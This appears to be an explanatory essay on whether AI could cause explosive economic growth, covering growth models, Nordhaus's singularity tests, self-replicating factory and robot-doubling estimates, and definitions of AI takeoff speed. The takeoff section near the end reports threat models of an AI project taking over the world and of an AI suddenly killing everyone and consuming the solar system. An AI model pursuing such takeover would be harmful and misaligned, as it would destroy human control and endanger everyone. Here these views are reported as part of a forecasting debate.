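Hanson's estimate of the hunting era's doubling time is especially uncertain. It was 130,000 years in the early version that Finney quoted, and 224,000 after Hanson replaced a few population figures, which raised the speed-up to farming from about 140-fold to 246-fold. In *Testing My Growth Model*, he admitted that data on the early eras is "pretty poor". The uncertainty matters because one of his only two speed-ups depends on the hunting era.

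### A century and a half of steady growth

The best data show no acceleration in growth. According to Roodman, income per person in the United States has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820, and Davidson puts growth in the leading economies at about 2% a year for the past 150 years.

Roodman finds this steadiness harder to explain than acceleration, because standard growth models produce constant growth only if economists build it into them. The most plausible source is steady population growth, but US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s. He therefore cannot rule out that the past two centuries were a temporary departure from faster-than-exponential growth. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, his Coefficient Giving essay for general readers, he adds that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation.

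Some economists doubt that productivity grows exponentially. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, found that it rises by a roughly constant amount each year instead of a constant percentage. If productivity starts at 100 and gains 2 points a year, its growth rate falls from 2% to 1% in 50 years. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, report that this pattern also predicts productivity better over long periods. However, Philippon also found that the yearly gain increased suddenly around 1650, 1830 and 1930. A fourth increase is possible, but three within 300 years do not suggest a hundredfold jump.

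### Nordhaus's tests

William Nordhaus used the tests that Davidson cited to check US data for early signs of acceleration. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2017) argued that faster computers alone would not produce explosive growth, because people "cannot eat the electronic output". Explosive growth would also require computing to replace other inputs easily, the condition that Jones and Tonetti later examined. Nordhaus derived one test from what consumers buy and six from how businesses produce.

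| What Nordhaus measured | Sign of an approaching singularity | Finding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spending on 89 kinds of goods and services since 1929 | Shifts towards whatever gets cheaper fastest | No, a slight shift the other way |
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour | Above 1 | Unclear, close to 1 |
| Productivity growth since 1890 | Rising | No, it peaked in the 1950s |
| Capital's share of income | Rising towards 100% | Yes, by about half a point a year since 2000 |
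| Capital relative to output since 1960 | Rising faster and faster | No, it fell slowly |
| Computers, software and similar assets as a share of all capital | Rising towards 100% | Yes, but slowly |
| Productivity growth outside information technology | Rising, if official figures miss the benefits of better computers | No |

Nordhaus dated the singularity to the year when growth passes 20% a year. In his simulation, this happens when about 80% of income goes to capital. If capital's share keeps rising at its recent pace, it would reach that level around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital would take more than a century to become dominant enough to produce such growth.

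These dates assume that the trends continue in a straight line. AI that could suddenly do many more jobs would break those trends, and Nordhaus's data end around 2015, when computers could do far less. In *Failed Singularity Model*, a response to an early draft, Hanson accepted that the data contradicted most of the model's predictions but pointed out that other models of a singularity were possible. The tests are therefore good evidence that ordinary computing was not leading to explosive growth, but weak evidence about machines that replace workers.

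Stanford University researchers now update the exercise every month. They kept three of Nordhaus's production tests (productivity growth, capital's share of income and information capital) and added measures such as interest rates and electricity generation. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) reports that in May 2026 seven of twelve indicators showed no evidence of transformation, three showed mild evidence and two showed strong evidence. The 1 July edition of *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) lists mild evidence for real interest rates, up from none.

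The two strong indicators are capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets. Both had been rising for years, and the Stanford method counts the continuation of an old trend as evidence, so neither points specifically to AI. Growth in output and productivity remained ordinary. The researchers also track how much of the price of electronics goes to capital instead of labour across the whole supply chain. That share would reach 100% if machines made electronics without human work, but it has been flat or slightly falling.

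US labour productivity rose about 2.5% over the year to the first quarter of 2026, according to *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, an analysis from CSIS, a Washington think tank. But total factor productivity, which also accounts for the amount of capital, rose only 0.07% after adjustment for how intensively businesses used their existing workers and equipment.

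These indicators should give years of warning if growth accelerates smoothly, but they might give almost none before a change like the one Hanson described. In his illustration, a new growth mode becomes noticeable in 2041, when the growth rate is only 6% above its usual level, for example 5.0% instead of 4.7%. The year before, the difference is too small to detect. By 2047, the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

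## How fast fully automated industry could double

An industry that supplies itself can grow no faster than it can copy its own equipment. Its doubling time is roughly the value of everything needed to make a copy, including mines and power stations, divided by the yearly output used for copying. Suppose automated plants worth $100 billion put $50 billion of output a year into new plants, after replacing what wears out. They would build a second set in two years. If each new plant helps build the rest as soon as it is finished, doubling takes about 17 months. If the owners consume half of the $50 billion, doubling takes twice as long.

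### Factories on the Moon and robots in the desert

Engineers estimated such doubling times before economists did. In 1980 a NASA team designed a factory that would mine the surface of the Moon and build copies of itself. According to Freitas and Merkle, it would weigh 100 tons and was supposed to copy itself in a year. Freitas, who helped edit the study, wrote in 1981 that research and development should cost a tiny fraction of national income and that the necessary launch facilities should be available within two or three decades. NASA would have to launch only the first factory. If every factory copied itself once a year, there would be 1,024 after ten years, weighing about 100,000 tons in total.

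Factories that stay where they are built soon run out of room. Freitas and Merkle cite a calculation that identical units packed side by side on a surface can double for only three to five generations, depending on their shape. After that, only the units at the edge have space for a copy. To keep doubling, the system must move parts or finished factories to open ground, so it also has to copy its transport equipment.

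In 1995 the physicists Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt proposed a version for deserts on Earth in *Exponential Growth of Large Self-Reproducing Machine Systems*. Small robots called auxons would run on electrified ceramic tracks among solar panels. Some would scrape up topsoil and carry it to ovens, and others would turn the resulting metals and silicon into more panels, tracks and robots. According to Freitas and Merkle's summary, the robots were 10 to 30 centimetres in size, with about one for every ten square metres, and their number would double every three to six months. Davis (1998) gave the Extropians list the full reference in *Errata Re*, a few weeks after the debate on Vinge.

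*Robot, Build Thyself*, Bass's magazine feature about the project, reports that a million square kilometres of auxons could produce 25 times the world's electricity at the time, and that developing them might cost between $1 billion and $100 billion. It also says that a colony the size of a football field, doubling every six months, could cover the continent in ten years. But twenty doublings would enlarge the colony only about a millionfold, to 5,600 square kilometres, a little smaller than Delaware. Covering North America in ten years would require a doubling every 3.7 months.

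Lackner and Wendt avoided scarce materials by using carbon and silicon to strip the oxygen from metal ores, at temperatures of up to 2,300°C. Freitas and Merkle note that hydrogen would leak at such temperatures and could explode. More fundamentally, Lackner and Wendt's paper doesn't list the elements that the robots, furnaces and chip plant would contain, so it never shows that the colony could make all its own parts. Orders for any parts it couldn't make would double along with the colony. If a million 20-kilogram robots needed outside suppliers for 1% of their weight, they would need 200 tons of parts at first and about 200,000 tons after ten doublings.

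Freitas and Merkle also compared designs like these with living things, and found that copying time rises with roughly the fourth root of weight, so something 16 times as heavy takes twice as long. The fit is loose for large machines. A self-copying space probe that Freitas designed weighs 4.4 times as much as the NASA factory but would take 54 times as long to copy itself. Nobody has built any of these machines, so their copying times are their designers' estimates.

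### Three stages of an industrial explosion

More recent research assumes that AI can already do people's mental work and examines how quickly physical production could follow. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a Forethought research note they describe as rough, Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect an industrial explosion to begin after an intelligence explosion and to move more slowly. A company can run millions of copies of a new AI system almost at once, but it would need years to make millions of robots.

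They describe three stages. AI first directs human workers, then robots replace the workers and build more robots, and finally very small machines build things with atomic precision, much as Drexler proposed. During the first stage, workers might wear cameras and microphones so that AI could advise them as they worked and reorganise whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this would raise physical output about tenfold:

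| Source of the gain | Size | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More productive workers | 2-fold | In studies of mostly manual jobs, the very best workers produce 1.6 to 1.9 times the average |
| Better-run firms | 3-fold | Firms well above average are 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as the average firm |
| More manual workers | 2-fold | People whose office jobs AI has taken move to physical work |

All three figures look generous. An average factory worker may need the best worker's strength and dexterity, as well as good instructions, to match their output. The best firms tend to have better staff, so multiplying the first two gains counts some of the same advantage twice. Manual workers also outnumber office workers worldwide, so there are too few office workers to double the manual workforce. With gains of 1.5, 2 and 1.3 instead, output would rise about fourfold. One commenter on the forum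 version of *The Industrial Explosion* raised the opposite concern, that the studies understate the possible gain because a few workers may be far better than average.

The growth from better-directed workers ends once they are as productive as people can be. After that, industry can keep doubling only if robots build robots. Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate how long the first such doubling would take.

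One estimate starts from US manufacturing, which in 2022 had $5.4 trillion of equipment and buildings and added $2.6 trillion of value. At that rate, it could produce output equal in value to that stock in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar then assume that AI management would speed this up two to four times, which cuts the doubling time to a year or less. The two-year figure comes from the data, but the speed-up is a judgement about how well AI would run factories. The $5.4 trillion also leaves out the mines, power stations and roads that manufacturers depend on, which would eventually have to double too.

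The other estimate is based on how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, and was twice as productive per hour, would do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But that price includes only a small part of the cost of the factory, which manufacturers spread over many years. If they had to double the number of factories every year, they would have to recover in one year a cost they normally spread over ten. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthen the estimate to between one and two years, then cut it to about one because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose salaries are part of a robot's price. They give this method less weight than the other. Their overall answer is "on the order of a year" in the main text but "a few years" in the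 appendix.

Both methods assume that the owners reinvest everything. One author acknowledged this in reply to a commenter and said that the economy now reinvests about 20% of its output, and that doublings would take five times as long if that continued. A one-year doubling would then take five years, which is growth of 15% a year, half the threshold for explosive growth.

### From a year to a week

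Davidson and Hadshar expect later doublings to be much faster because manufacturers learn from experience. In many industries, costs fall by a similar proportion every time production doubles. For the economy as a whole, production has to double about three times before costs halve. Halving costs took one to ten doublings in chemicals and two to ten in energy, but only a fifth of a doubling in computer chips. The only figure for robots, one doubling, comes from the investment firm ARK Invest, which did not publish its data. Davidson and Hadshar settle on a range of one to five doublings.

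If robots become half as hard to make, the same machines can make them twice as fast, so the doubling time halves. Starting from one year, this gives:

| Doublings needed to halve the doubling time | Wait until robots double in under a week | Growth in robots by then |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 years | 64-fold |
| 3 | 6 years | 260,000-fold |
| 5 | 10 years | A billionfold |

Earth may not have room for that much growth. Davidson and Hadshar calculate that 5% of the sunlight reaching the planet could power 100 trillion humanoid robots at 100 watts each, a billion times as many as people had built by 2025. If robot numbers could grow that much, even the slowest curve in the table would reach a doubling every few days. But the robots would also need factories, smelters and vehicles, which already exist in large numbers and use a lot of energy. In a footnote, Davidson and Hadshar estimate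 that world energy use could grow a thousandfold to ten-thousandfold, or 10 to 13 doublings. If energy use grew in step with industry, the doubling time on the middle curve would fall only to two to five weeks before energy use reached this limit, and on the slowest curve only to two to three months.

At the other extreme, their calculation gives a doubling time of less than a second on the fastest curve. No factory could copy itself that fast, so the curve has to flatten well before that point, but it is hard to tell from past industries where.

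Davidson and Hadshar use living things as a better guide. In good conditions, fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, and both have brains capable of complicated behaviour. But neither animal has to grow its own food, and Szabo raised the same objection about bacteria. Duckweed, which a commenter mentioned, is a fairer example because it lives on sunlight, water and dissolved minerals and can double in a day or two, though it can't build industrial equipment such as power stations.

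The authors first called doubling times of days or weeks an upper bound on speed. When a reader asked why evolution should have found the fastest possible design, one of them withdrew the term and said the true limit could be faster or slower. In a later podcast, Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill again discussed the case for weekly doublings. That case depends on robots improving enormously, so it is much weaker than the case for a first doubling within a few years.

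### What the accounts of American industry imply

Binder's estimate of about one doubling a year assumes that technology doesn't improve beyond the automation itself. His method, explained in the technical posts *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed such tables in the 1930s, and American military planners later used them to study how fast industry could mobilise for war.

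Binder divides the 2017 US tables into 398 sectors and adds data on how much equipment each sector owns and how fast that equipment wears out. He first treats labour as free and calculates how fast the whole system could grow if it reinvested all its output and made only what it needed to reproduce itself.

Suppose an economy makes a single product, and each dollar of yearly output uses up 50 cents of materials and power and 5 cents of equipment, and takes 75 cents' worth of equipment to produce. If the remaining 45 cents all goes to new equipment, it adds 60 cents of yearly output. The economy then grows at a rate of 0.6 a year, compounded continuously, and doubles every 14 months.

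With many sectors, the condition becomes

x = Ax + Dx + gBx,

where x lists the output of every sector and g is the growth rate. The tables of numbers A, D and B give the materials, replacement equipment and total equipment that each unit of output requires. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to find the highest growth rate that all sectors can sustain together. The solution also gives the mix of industries that achieves it, which looks very different from today's economy. Machinery rises from 1% of output to 17%, and construction from 5% to nearly 20%.

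With labour free and plants running as they do now, Binder finds a growth rate of 0.61 a year. He then adds the costs that the first calculation leaves out. Converted to doubling times in years, his results are:

| Costs included so far | Plants run as now | Plants run day and night, with maintenance stops | Plants never stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (free labour) | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Robots and computers to replace workers | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
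| Doubled mining and fuel costs | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Delays in building and installation | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Some output consumed | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the last two columns. Consumption makes the largest difference. The last row comes from a standard model of saving, which he offers only as an illustration because nobody knows how much people would save in such an economy. At current operating hours, a three-year doubling time means growth of 26% a year, slightly below the usual threshold. He also measures physical output, which could grow faster than gross world product.

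The estimate assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 and that one $425,000 computer server can do the mental work of about 130 people. In an article for general readers, Binder wrote that a tenfold rise in such costs would not affect growth significantly. But in his technical tables, such a rise lengthens the doubling time at current operating hours from 1.2 years to 2.1. That is still fast, but the slowdown would matter if early robots were expensive or broke down often.

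The result does not depend much on using American data. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation with coarser data for 18 rich countries. Doubling times ranged from about 1.0 years in France and Finland to 1.8 in Germany, excluding Ireland and Britain, whose figures he considered unreliable. He could not find good data for China but expects a somewhat shorter doubling time there.

By his figures, running every plant every hour of the week would roughly double the output of existing equipment, which also casts doubt on the tenfold gain from AI-directed workers. The rest of that gain would have to come from producing more per machine-hour or from new machines, which take time to build.

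Binder thinks the result would not change much if a few tasks still needed people. If people had to do one task in 20, and workers from the other 19 could move to it, production could grow 20-fold, or a little over four doublings, before it ran short of workers.

### The first doubling takes longer

The United States makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery for its economy to grow as fast as possible. In the second part of the series, Binder calculates how quickly the country could shift to the fastest-growing mix of industries without letting consumption fall. In this calculation, output of machinery and metals doubles within months, because the country produces so little of them compared with what rapid growth requires. Electricity takes longest, because the industry is already large and needs a lot of equipment for each extra unit of power.

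If half of all output went into investment and new equipment took six months to come into use, electricity output would double after 4.3 years and double again 2.3 years later. Growth would average about 17% a year during the first doubling and 35% during the second. Scrapping shops and offices for parts would save a few months at most.

The timing depends little on how much investors put in at the start, because a sector that doubles roughly every year soon outgrows its initial funding. In a simpler version of the model, the economy doubles in about five years if investors divert 13% of national output to automated industry, and in about twelve years if they divert 0.1%. All these timelines start when AI can do every necessary job.

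Actual robot production gives a more modest starting point. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimated it for Epoch AI:

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
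| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

The average doubling time across the five types is about three years. Denain and Rivière distrust the six-month figure for humanoids, because there are so few of them and most buyers want them for research or publicity. The six-month figure also isn't a measure of self-reproduction. A new industry can double quickly while it buys steel, motors and electricity from a much larger economy, as makers of smartphones and solar panels did. Binder's calculation is about the much slower growth that is possible when the suppliers have to double too.

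Denain and Rivière looked at wartime industry to see how far a surge in demand could speed up production. American fighter plane output grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War effort and 2.8-fold a year during it. In the most comparable cases, such shocks multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. With a similar surge, robotic arms, drones and wheeled robots would double every 10 to 16 months.

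The tightest limit Denain and Rivière found was the supply of precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb slowly. A typical humanoid has 20 to 40 of them. If every suitable reducer made today went into humanoids, manufacturers could build about 500,000 robots a year, 30 times as many as in 2025. Cameras, batteries and bearings are plentiful by comparison. Reducers don't need the extreme precision of computer chips, and Denain and Rivière think reducer output could rise 10- to 30-fold by 2030 if demand surged.

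Denain and Rivière conclude that three years after such a surge, the world could clearly make 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. In Binder's model, where plants run day and night, more than 20 million robots are in use after about four years. The two paths match only near the top of Denain and Rivière's range, though Binder calls them broadly comparable. Denain and Rivière's estimate is cautious in one respect, since it assumes that human workers and managers run the expansion and mostly leaves out robots that build robots.

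### Energy and building time

A solar-powered industry has to gather enough energy to make its next set of panels. A panel's energy payback time is how long it takes to generate the energy used to make it. A commenter on Davidson and Hadshar's note cited a review that put this at one to four years, depending on the type of panel, and argued that a solar-powered factory therefore could not double in less than a year. The limit is slightly looser, because new panels can help power the production of others. With a one-year payback and all energy going into making panels, the doubling time would be about eight months. If half the energy went to robots, factories and everything else, the doubling time would be about 17 months, or five and a half years if the payback time were four years instead of one.

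Another commenter replied that payback times reflect current technology, and that duckweed shows how quickly a solar-powered system can grow. This is a good point about the ultimate limit, but Binder's estimate assumes current technology, so he calculated the doubling time if industry stopped burning fossil fuels. With industrial plants running day and night, and before accounting for building delays and consumption, it rises from 0.9 years to 1.5 with solar power and four hours of battery storage, or to 1.4 with nuclear power.

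The earlier table accounts for the change of energy source only by doubling mining and fuel costs, which adds much less. Applying the table's allowances for building delays and consumption to the solar figure instead gives a doubling time of more than three years and growth below 30% a year. In the comments on Binder's first post, a reader objected that four hours of storage is not nearly enough for reliable power, and Binder agreed, adding that batteries can be expensive. Cheaper panels and batteries could reverse the conclusion, but the estimate would then no longer be based only on existing methods.

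Building time slows growth more when growth is already fast, because equipment tied up in an unfinished plant could otherwise be making more equipment. Tesla's Shanghai car factory went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, according to Denain and Rivière, but comparable projects outside China usually take two years or more. In Binder's model, a two-year delay before new buildings come into use lengthens the doubling time from about 11 months to 17. The average delay between installing materials and using the building is only about half the construction time, because builders install some of the materials just before the end.

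Mines take longer to open than factories. One critic of Davidson and Hadshar cited typical figures of more than a decade from exploration to a feasibility study, 1.8 years for planning and permits, and 2.6 years for construction. One of the two replied that a three-year wait need not prevent yearly doublings, because a company could start eight times as many mines at once. The arithmetic is right, but the company would have to equip those mines from an economy one eighth the size of the one they would supply. If the average piece of mining equipment sat idle for a year and a half before use, its effective cost would roughly triple. Binder's figures suggest that this would lengthen a doubling time of 11 months to between 12 and 17 months. Exploration is harder to speed up, although the first few doublings could use deposits that geologists have already found.

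### Ore, parts, permits and heat

Minerals seem a weaker limit. Iron is plentiful, and an industrial economy ten times as large would need only about 1.4 times as much mining equipment per ton. Copper is scarcer. People have mined about 800 million tons of it, most of which is still in use, so doubling the world's equipment would take roughly as much again. Known resources are more than twice that amount, but the ore gets poorer as mining continues. Binder estimates that in an economy ten times the present size, each ton of copper would need 3.3 times as much mining equipment. Manufacturers could replace much of the copper with aluminium, though this makes motors about 30% larger.

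Oil would run short first. About 1,500 billion barrels remain, and Binder estimates that doubling the world's capital stock would use 700 to 1,000 billion of them. A commenter pointed out that companies can make oil from coal or natural gas. Electrifying would also help, though it would slow growth, as already described.

Davidson and Hadshar argue more generally that shortages of materials have never capped economic growth, because people found substitutes or new deposits. A reader answered that the economy had gone through only four or five tenfold expansions in 10,000 years. That record makes a serious shortage unlikely during the next tenfold expansion, but it is much weaker evidence about the next thousandfold one. This point applies especially to doublings in days or weeks, which on most of the learning curves come only after a very large expansion.

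Specialised parts may be a bigger problem than ores in the early years. One of Binder's readers expected advanced computer chips to be the main bottleneck, because the industry is extremely complex and its equipment takes a long time to make. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the equipment needed and that higher production can make up for long waits. He admitted that he had not studied the question in detail and that a shortage could be hidden inside a larger sector of his tables. Precision reducers, for example, are a trivial part of the machinery industry by value, so an input-output table would not show that a shortage of them could hold up millions of robots.

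Forethought's summary of an interview with Binder describes annual doubling as possible even under heavy regulation. American data include what firms spent on complying with regulations in 2017, but they cover only mines and factories that obtained permission. An industry that doubled every year would need twice as many permits each year as the year before. An agency that approved 100 mines in the first year would have to approve 12,800 in the eighth. Competition between countries would give governments a reason to speed up approvals, but it would not reduce opposition from people living near the mines.

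Waste heat would limit industrial growth on Earth whatever governments did. Nearly all the energy that industry uses ends up as heat, and Davidson and Hadshar warn that producing much more energy than the Earth receives from the Sun would make the planet uninhabitable. Well below that level, heat equal to 1% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs would warm it by about 0.6°C, and 10% would warm it by about 6°C, before any feedback from the climate. If people now use about a ten-thousandth as much energy as the Earth absorbs, ten doublings of energy use would reach the 10% level. Solar panels add less heat than nuclear plants because they mostly use sunlight that the ground would have absorbed anyway, but they need land. At one doubling a year, an industry powered by nuclear energy could grow for about a decade before it had to slow down, become far more efficient or move off the planet.

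## What "takeoff speed" has meant since the 1990s

Much of the debate about fast and slow "takeoff" has concerned something other than industrial growth, and people have measured the length of a takeoff between different events. A five-year transition would have been far too quick for a soft takeoff as Vinge described it in the 1990s, but it can count as slow under a widely used definition from 2018.

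### Hard, soft or not at all

In a 1998 message to the Extropians email list, Vinge described three possible futures: a hard takeoff, a soft takeoff, and "the null", in which the singularity would not happen or nobody would recognise it. He gave no length for either takeoff in the message. In his 1993 article, the fast version took between a day and a couple of months, and Hanson's 1998 comment gave the length of Vinge's soft takeoff as about a century. A ten-year transition did not clearly fit either category.

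Vinge expected takeoff speed to depend on the route. He saw a "high possibility of a hard takeoff" if people built AI directly. If they instead used computers to amplify human intelligence, progress might be slow at first but explosive once the method worked, and it could surprise the public because the research behind it might seem unrelated. The gentlest route was "Metaman", in which people and their machines gradually merge into something like a single organism. An audience member at a 1982 conference had said that this version happened centuries ago.

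Hanson forwarded the message to the list on 16 September. In it, Vinge also ranked the outcomes he would bet on, although he called betting "really foolish now". He hoped for a soft takeoff, but he ranked a very hard one first, with intelligence spread across many small networked devices. The failure of software engineering, which would mean no singularity, came second, and intelligence amplification and Metaman tied for third. Vinge gave no probabilities, so he may have thought a very hard takeoff was the most likely outcome but still less likely than not.

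The message exasperated Hanson, who had organised the whole discussion around Vinge's ideas. He replied that Vinge had "dramatic opinions" about the speed of change but was not willing to elaborate on or defend them. He made the same complaint about Drexler, who had written a great deal about nanotechnology and privately expressed dramatic views about its speed but, as far as Hanson knew, had never defended them in public.

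This was a little unfair to both men, since Vinge had given a reason for expecting rapid change and Drexler had published how long his assembler would take to copy itself. But Hanson wanted a number for how quickly a whole economy would change as a result, and neither had worked one out.

### Growth rates or events

Hanson wanted to measure speed by the growth rate of the world economy. Early in the debate he used that measure to argue against the idea that progress speeds up as processors get faster. He wrote that growth had accelerated greatly over the past hundred thousand years, although human brains had not become faster. He added that computers had become enormously faster over the past century while the growth rate had hardly changed.

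Finney answered that computers might still be too small a part of the world's total thinking power to matter, and that they would probably dominate it within a few decades. Hanson found this view of growth plausible. But he estimated that even if computing power came to dominate the economy and kept growing at its usual pace, the economy might double only every two years, and he was not sure that this would be fast enough for Vinge's scenario. Most recent researchers would call that growth rate explosive, so Hanson, the leading sceptic of 1998, was judging Vinge's claim against a higher standard than theirs.

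In the exchange that Hanson posted on 18 September, Yudkowsky rejected growth rates as the measure and instead predicted "specific, concrete things", such as a superintelligence with a billion times a human's raw power. Hanson replied that such a prediction also needs a "when", because most people would accept that such a machine might exist within a billion years, and Yudkowsky was evidently claiming more than that. Hanson thought growth rates were a natural way to state the time, and that anyone who rejected them had to propose a substitute.

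In a post to the Extropians email list, Damien Sullivan gave an example that favours Yudkowsky. He imagined human beings dissolving into "an inhuman soup of thinking abilities" while an economist noticed only a modest increase in output. No novelist could write stories about such a world, so it would be a singularity in the most basic sense, but it would not show up as one in economic statistics. Conversely, output could grow 40% a year without any machine becoming cleverer than a person, if robots of ordinary intelligence built houses and power stations fast enough.

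### One project or many

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the blog posts in which Hanson and Yudkowsky resumed the argument in 2008, ten years later. "Foom" was their word for an AI improving itself very rapidly. This time they argued less about how to measure a takeoff and more about whether it would be local or global. In a local takeoff, one project pulls so far ahead that it could take over the world, while in a global takeoff many firms and countries improve together, buying from one another and copying each other's ideas.

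Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool. It would develop a set of tools that helped improve one another, keep the improvements to itself, and emerge only when its costs were so low that it could dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand professionals the first computer mouse they had seen, along with hypertext and video conferencing. The team understood the most powerful technology of its time years before almost anyone else, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up without dominating any industry.

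Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky found the comparison between a computer mouse and a self-improving AI "flabbergasting". Engelbart's tools, such as the mouse, made his engineers somewhat more productive, but the engineers still did the thinking. The AI Yudkowsky had in mind would improve its own thinking. The example is therefore good evidence about tools that people use, but weak evidence about machines that can do research alone.

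Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on more than the tone of their debate suggests. Hanson listed conditions that affect how likely one competitor is to win by a large margin. For example, a big lead is more likely if success depends on a few crucial design choices, and less likely if ideas leak or firms need each other's products. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list once Hanson had reworded its purpose, and added one condition of his own, which was how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of improvement. Hanson thought farming and industry had spread more evenly than earlier innovations because information had come to leak much more easily, and he took this as a good sign for the future.

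The old disagreement about measurement also came back. Hanson proposed measuring an AI by its total capacity to do things, "something like economic product". Since the world has roughly ten billion people, he reasoned, an AI able to take over the world would have to be about ten billion times as capable as one person. That is 33 doublings from human level, which would take two years if the AI's capacity doubled about every three weeks, or one week if it doubled about every five hours.

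Yudkowsky doubted that aggregate quantities measured what mattered. He gave the example of a new kind of wolf that is 20% better at hunting but burns 10% more energy. If the number of rabbits is fixed, there may end up being fewer wolves than before, and someone who counted wolves would conclude that the species had got worse.

Yudkowsky also relaxed his claim about time. He thought an AI might go through its foom in a week, but a foom that took two years "will still carry the weight of the argument". Hanson pointed out that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for two years would be difficult but hardly unheard of. On this view, two years is fast only because competitors and governments would respond more slowly. It could count as slow if everyone knew about the project and several rivals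 were close behind.

### Bostrom's timescales and Christiano's doublings

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) defined takeoff speed by how long the takeoff lasts. According to the summary in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. Bostrom chose these ranges by how much people could do during each. Over decades, governments could respond and engineers could test each more powerful system before building the next. If the takeoff lasted only a few hours, the outcome would depend almost entirely on what the leading project had done beforehand.

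Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly human-level abilities across the board, to superintelligence. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster of AI progress, calls this the classic definition in Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, but she finds the terms "AGI" and "superintelligence" "very slippery". Someone who sets a lower standard for AGI will date its arrival earlier and so measure a longer takeoff, even if the machines improve at the same rate.

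Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, returned to the measure that Hanson preferred. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he defined a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over some four-year interval (average growth of about 19% a year) before it doubles over any one-year interval (100%). Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives a fuller wording, which requires a "complete" four-year interval and adds that an eight-year doubling (9% a year) should also come before a two-year doubling (41%).

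The word "complete" matters because the test is informative only if the four years end before the one-year doubling begins. Any four years of growth that include a one-year doubling also include a doubling. Suppose the economy grows 4% in one year and then 8%, 16%, 32%, 64% and 128%. Output rises 2.7-fold in the four years before the final one, so the takeoff is slow, even though annual growth rose from 4% to 128% in five years. If growth were instead 4% for three years, then 20%, then 120%, output would rise only 35% in the four years before the doubling, and the takeoff would be fast.

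Christiano expected a slow takeoff because a worse version of something is easier to build, and a worse version of a very powerful AI would still have a large effect. He thought this reasoning had worked very well for past technologies, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. According to Astral Codex Ten, he put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

Christiano considered the comparison between chimpanzees and people the best argument on the other side. Human brains are only about four times as large as chimpanzee brains and similar in design, yet people build spaceships and chimpanzees do not. If AI crossed a similar threshold, earlier systems might be nearly useless. He answered that evolution never selected chimpanzees for doing science, whereas companies deliberately make each AI system as useful as they can, so they would not leave an easy improvement undiscovered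 for long.

In *Comments on "Takeoff Speeds"* (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky replied that intermediate systems would exist but might not matter. He compared them to the first nuclear reactor, which produced hardly any power an hour before it became self-sustaining. He also doubted that useful systems would raise output quickly. He argued that designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day would gain little, because most of the delay comes after the design. He mainly expected growth to stay around 5% a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone. If the AI then consumed the solar system within days, and this counted as output, the first one-year doubling of output would come without a four-year doubling before it.

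Events since then partly support both of them. AI systems far weaker than a superintelligence are already useful enough to write most of the code at a leading AI company, as Christiano's argument would suggest. But world output has kept growing at about its usual rate, as Yudkowsky expected. Both scenarios begin with ordinary growth, so the growth figures cannot yet show which is right.

Christiano's vocabulary also caused confusion. He argued that in a slow takeoff AI would transform the world sooner, because weaker systems would already have large effects before the most powerful ones arrived. Yudkowsky objected that people who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect those large effects to come later, counting from today. *Slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster* complained that people were still using "slow" this way seven years later, and that it would confuse policymakers.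 The post recommends "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard". These words help only if everyone remembers that a smooth takeoff can also be short.

### From 20% of tasks to all of them

In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023), Davidson distinguished how smooth a takeoff is from how long it lasts. He defined takeoff as the time between AI that could readily do 20% of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that could readily do 100%. "Readily" means that using AI for the task would be profitable and would take less than a year of engineering and reorganisation. The definition covers what AI could do, whether or not employers have adopted it.

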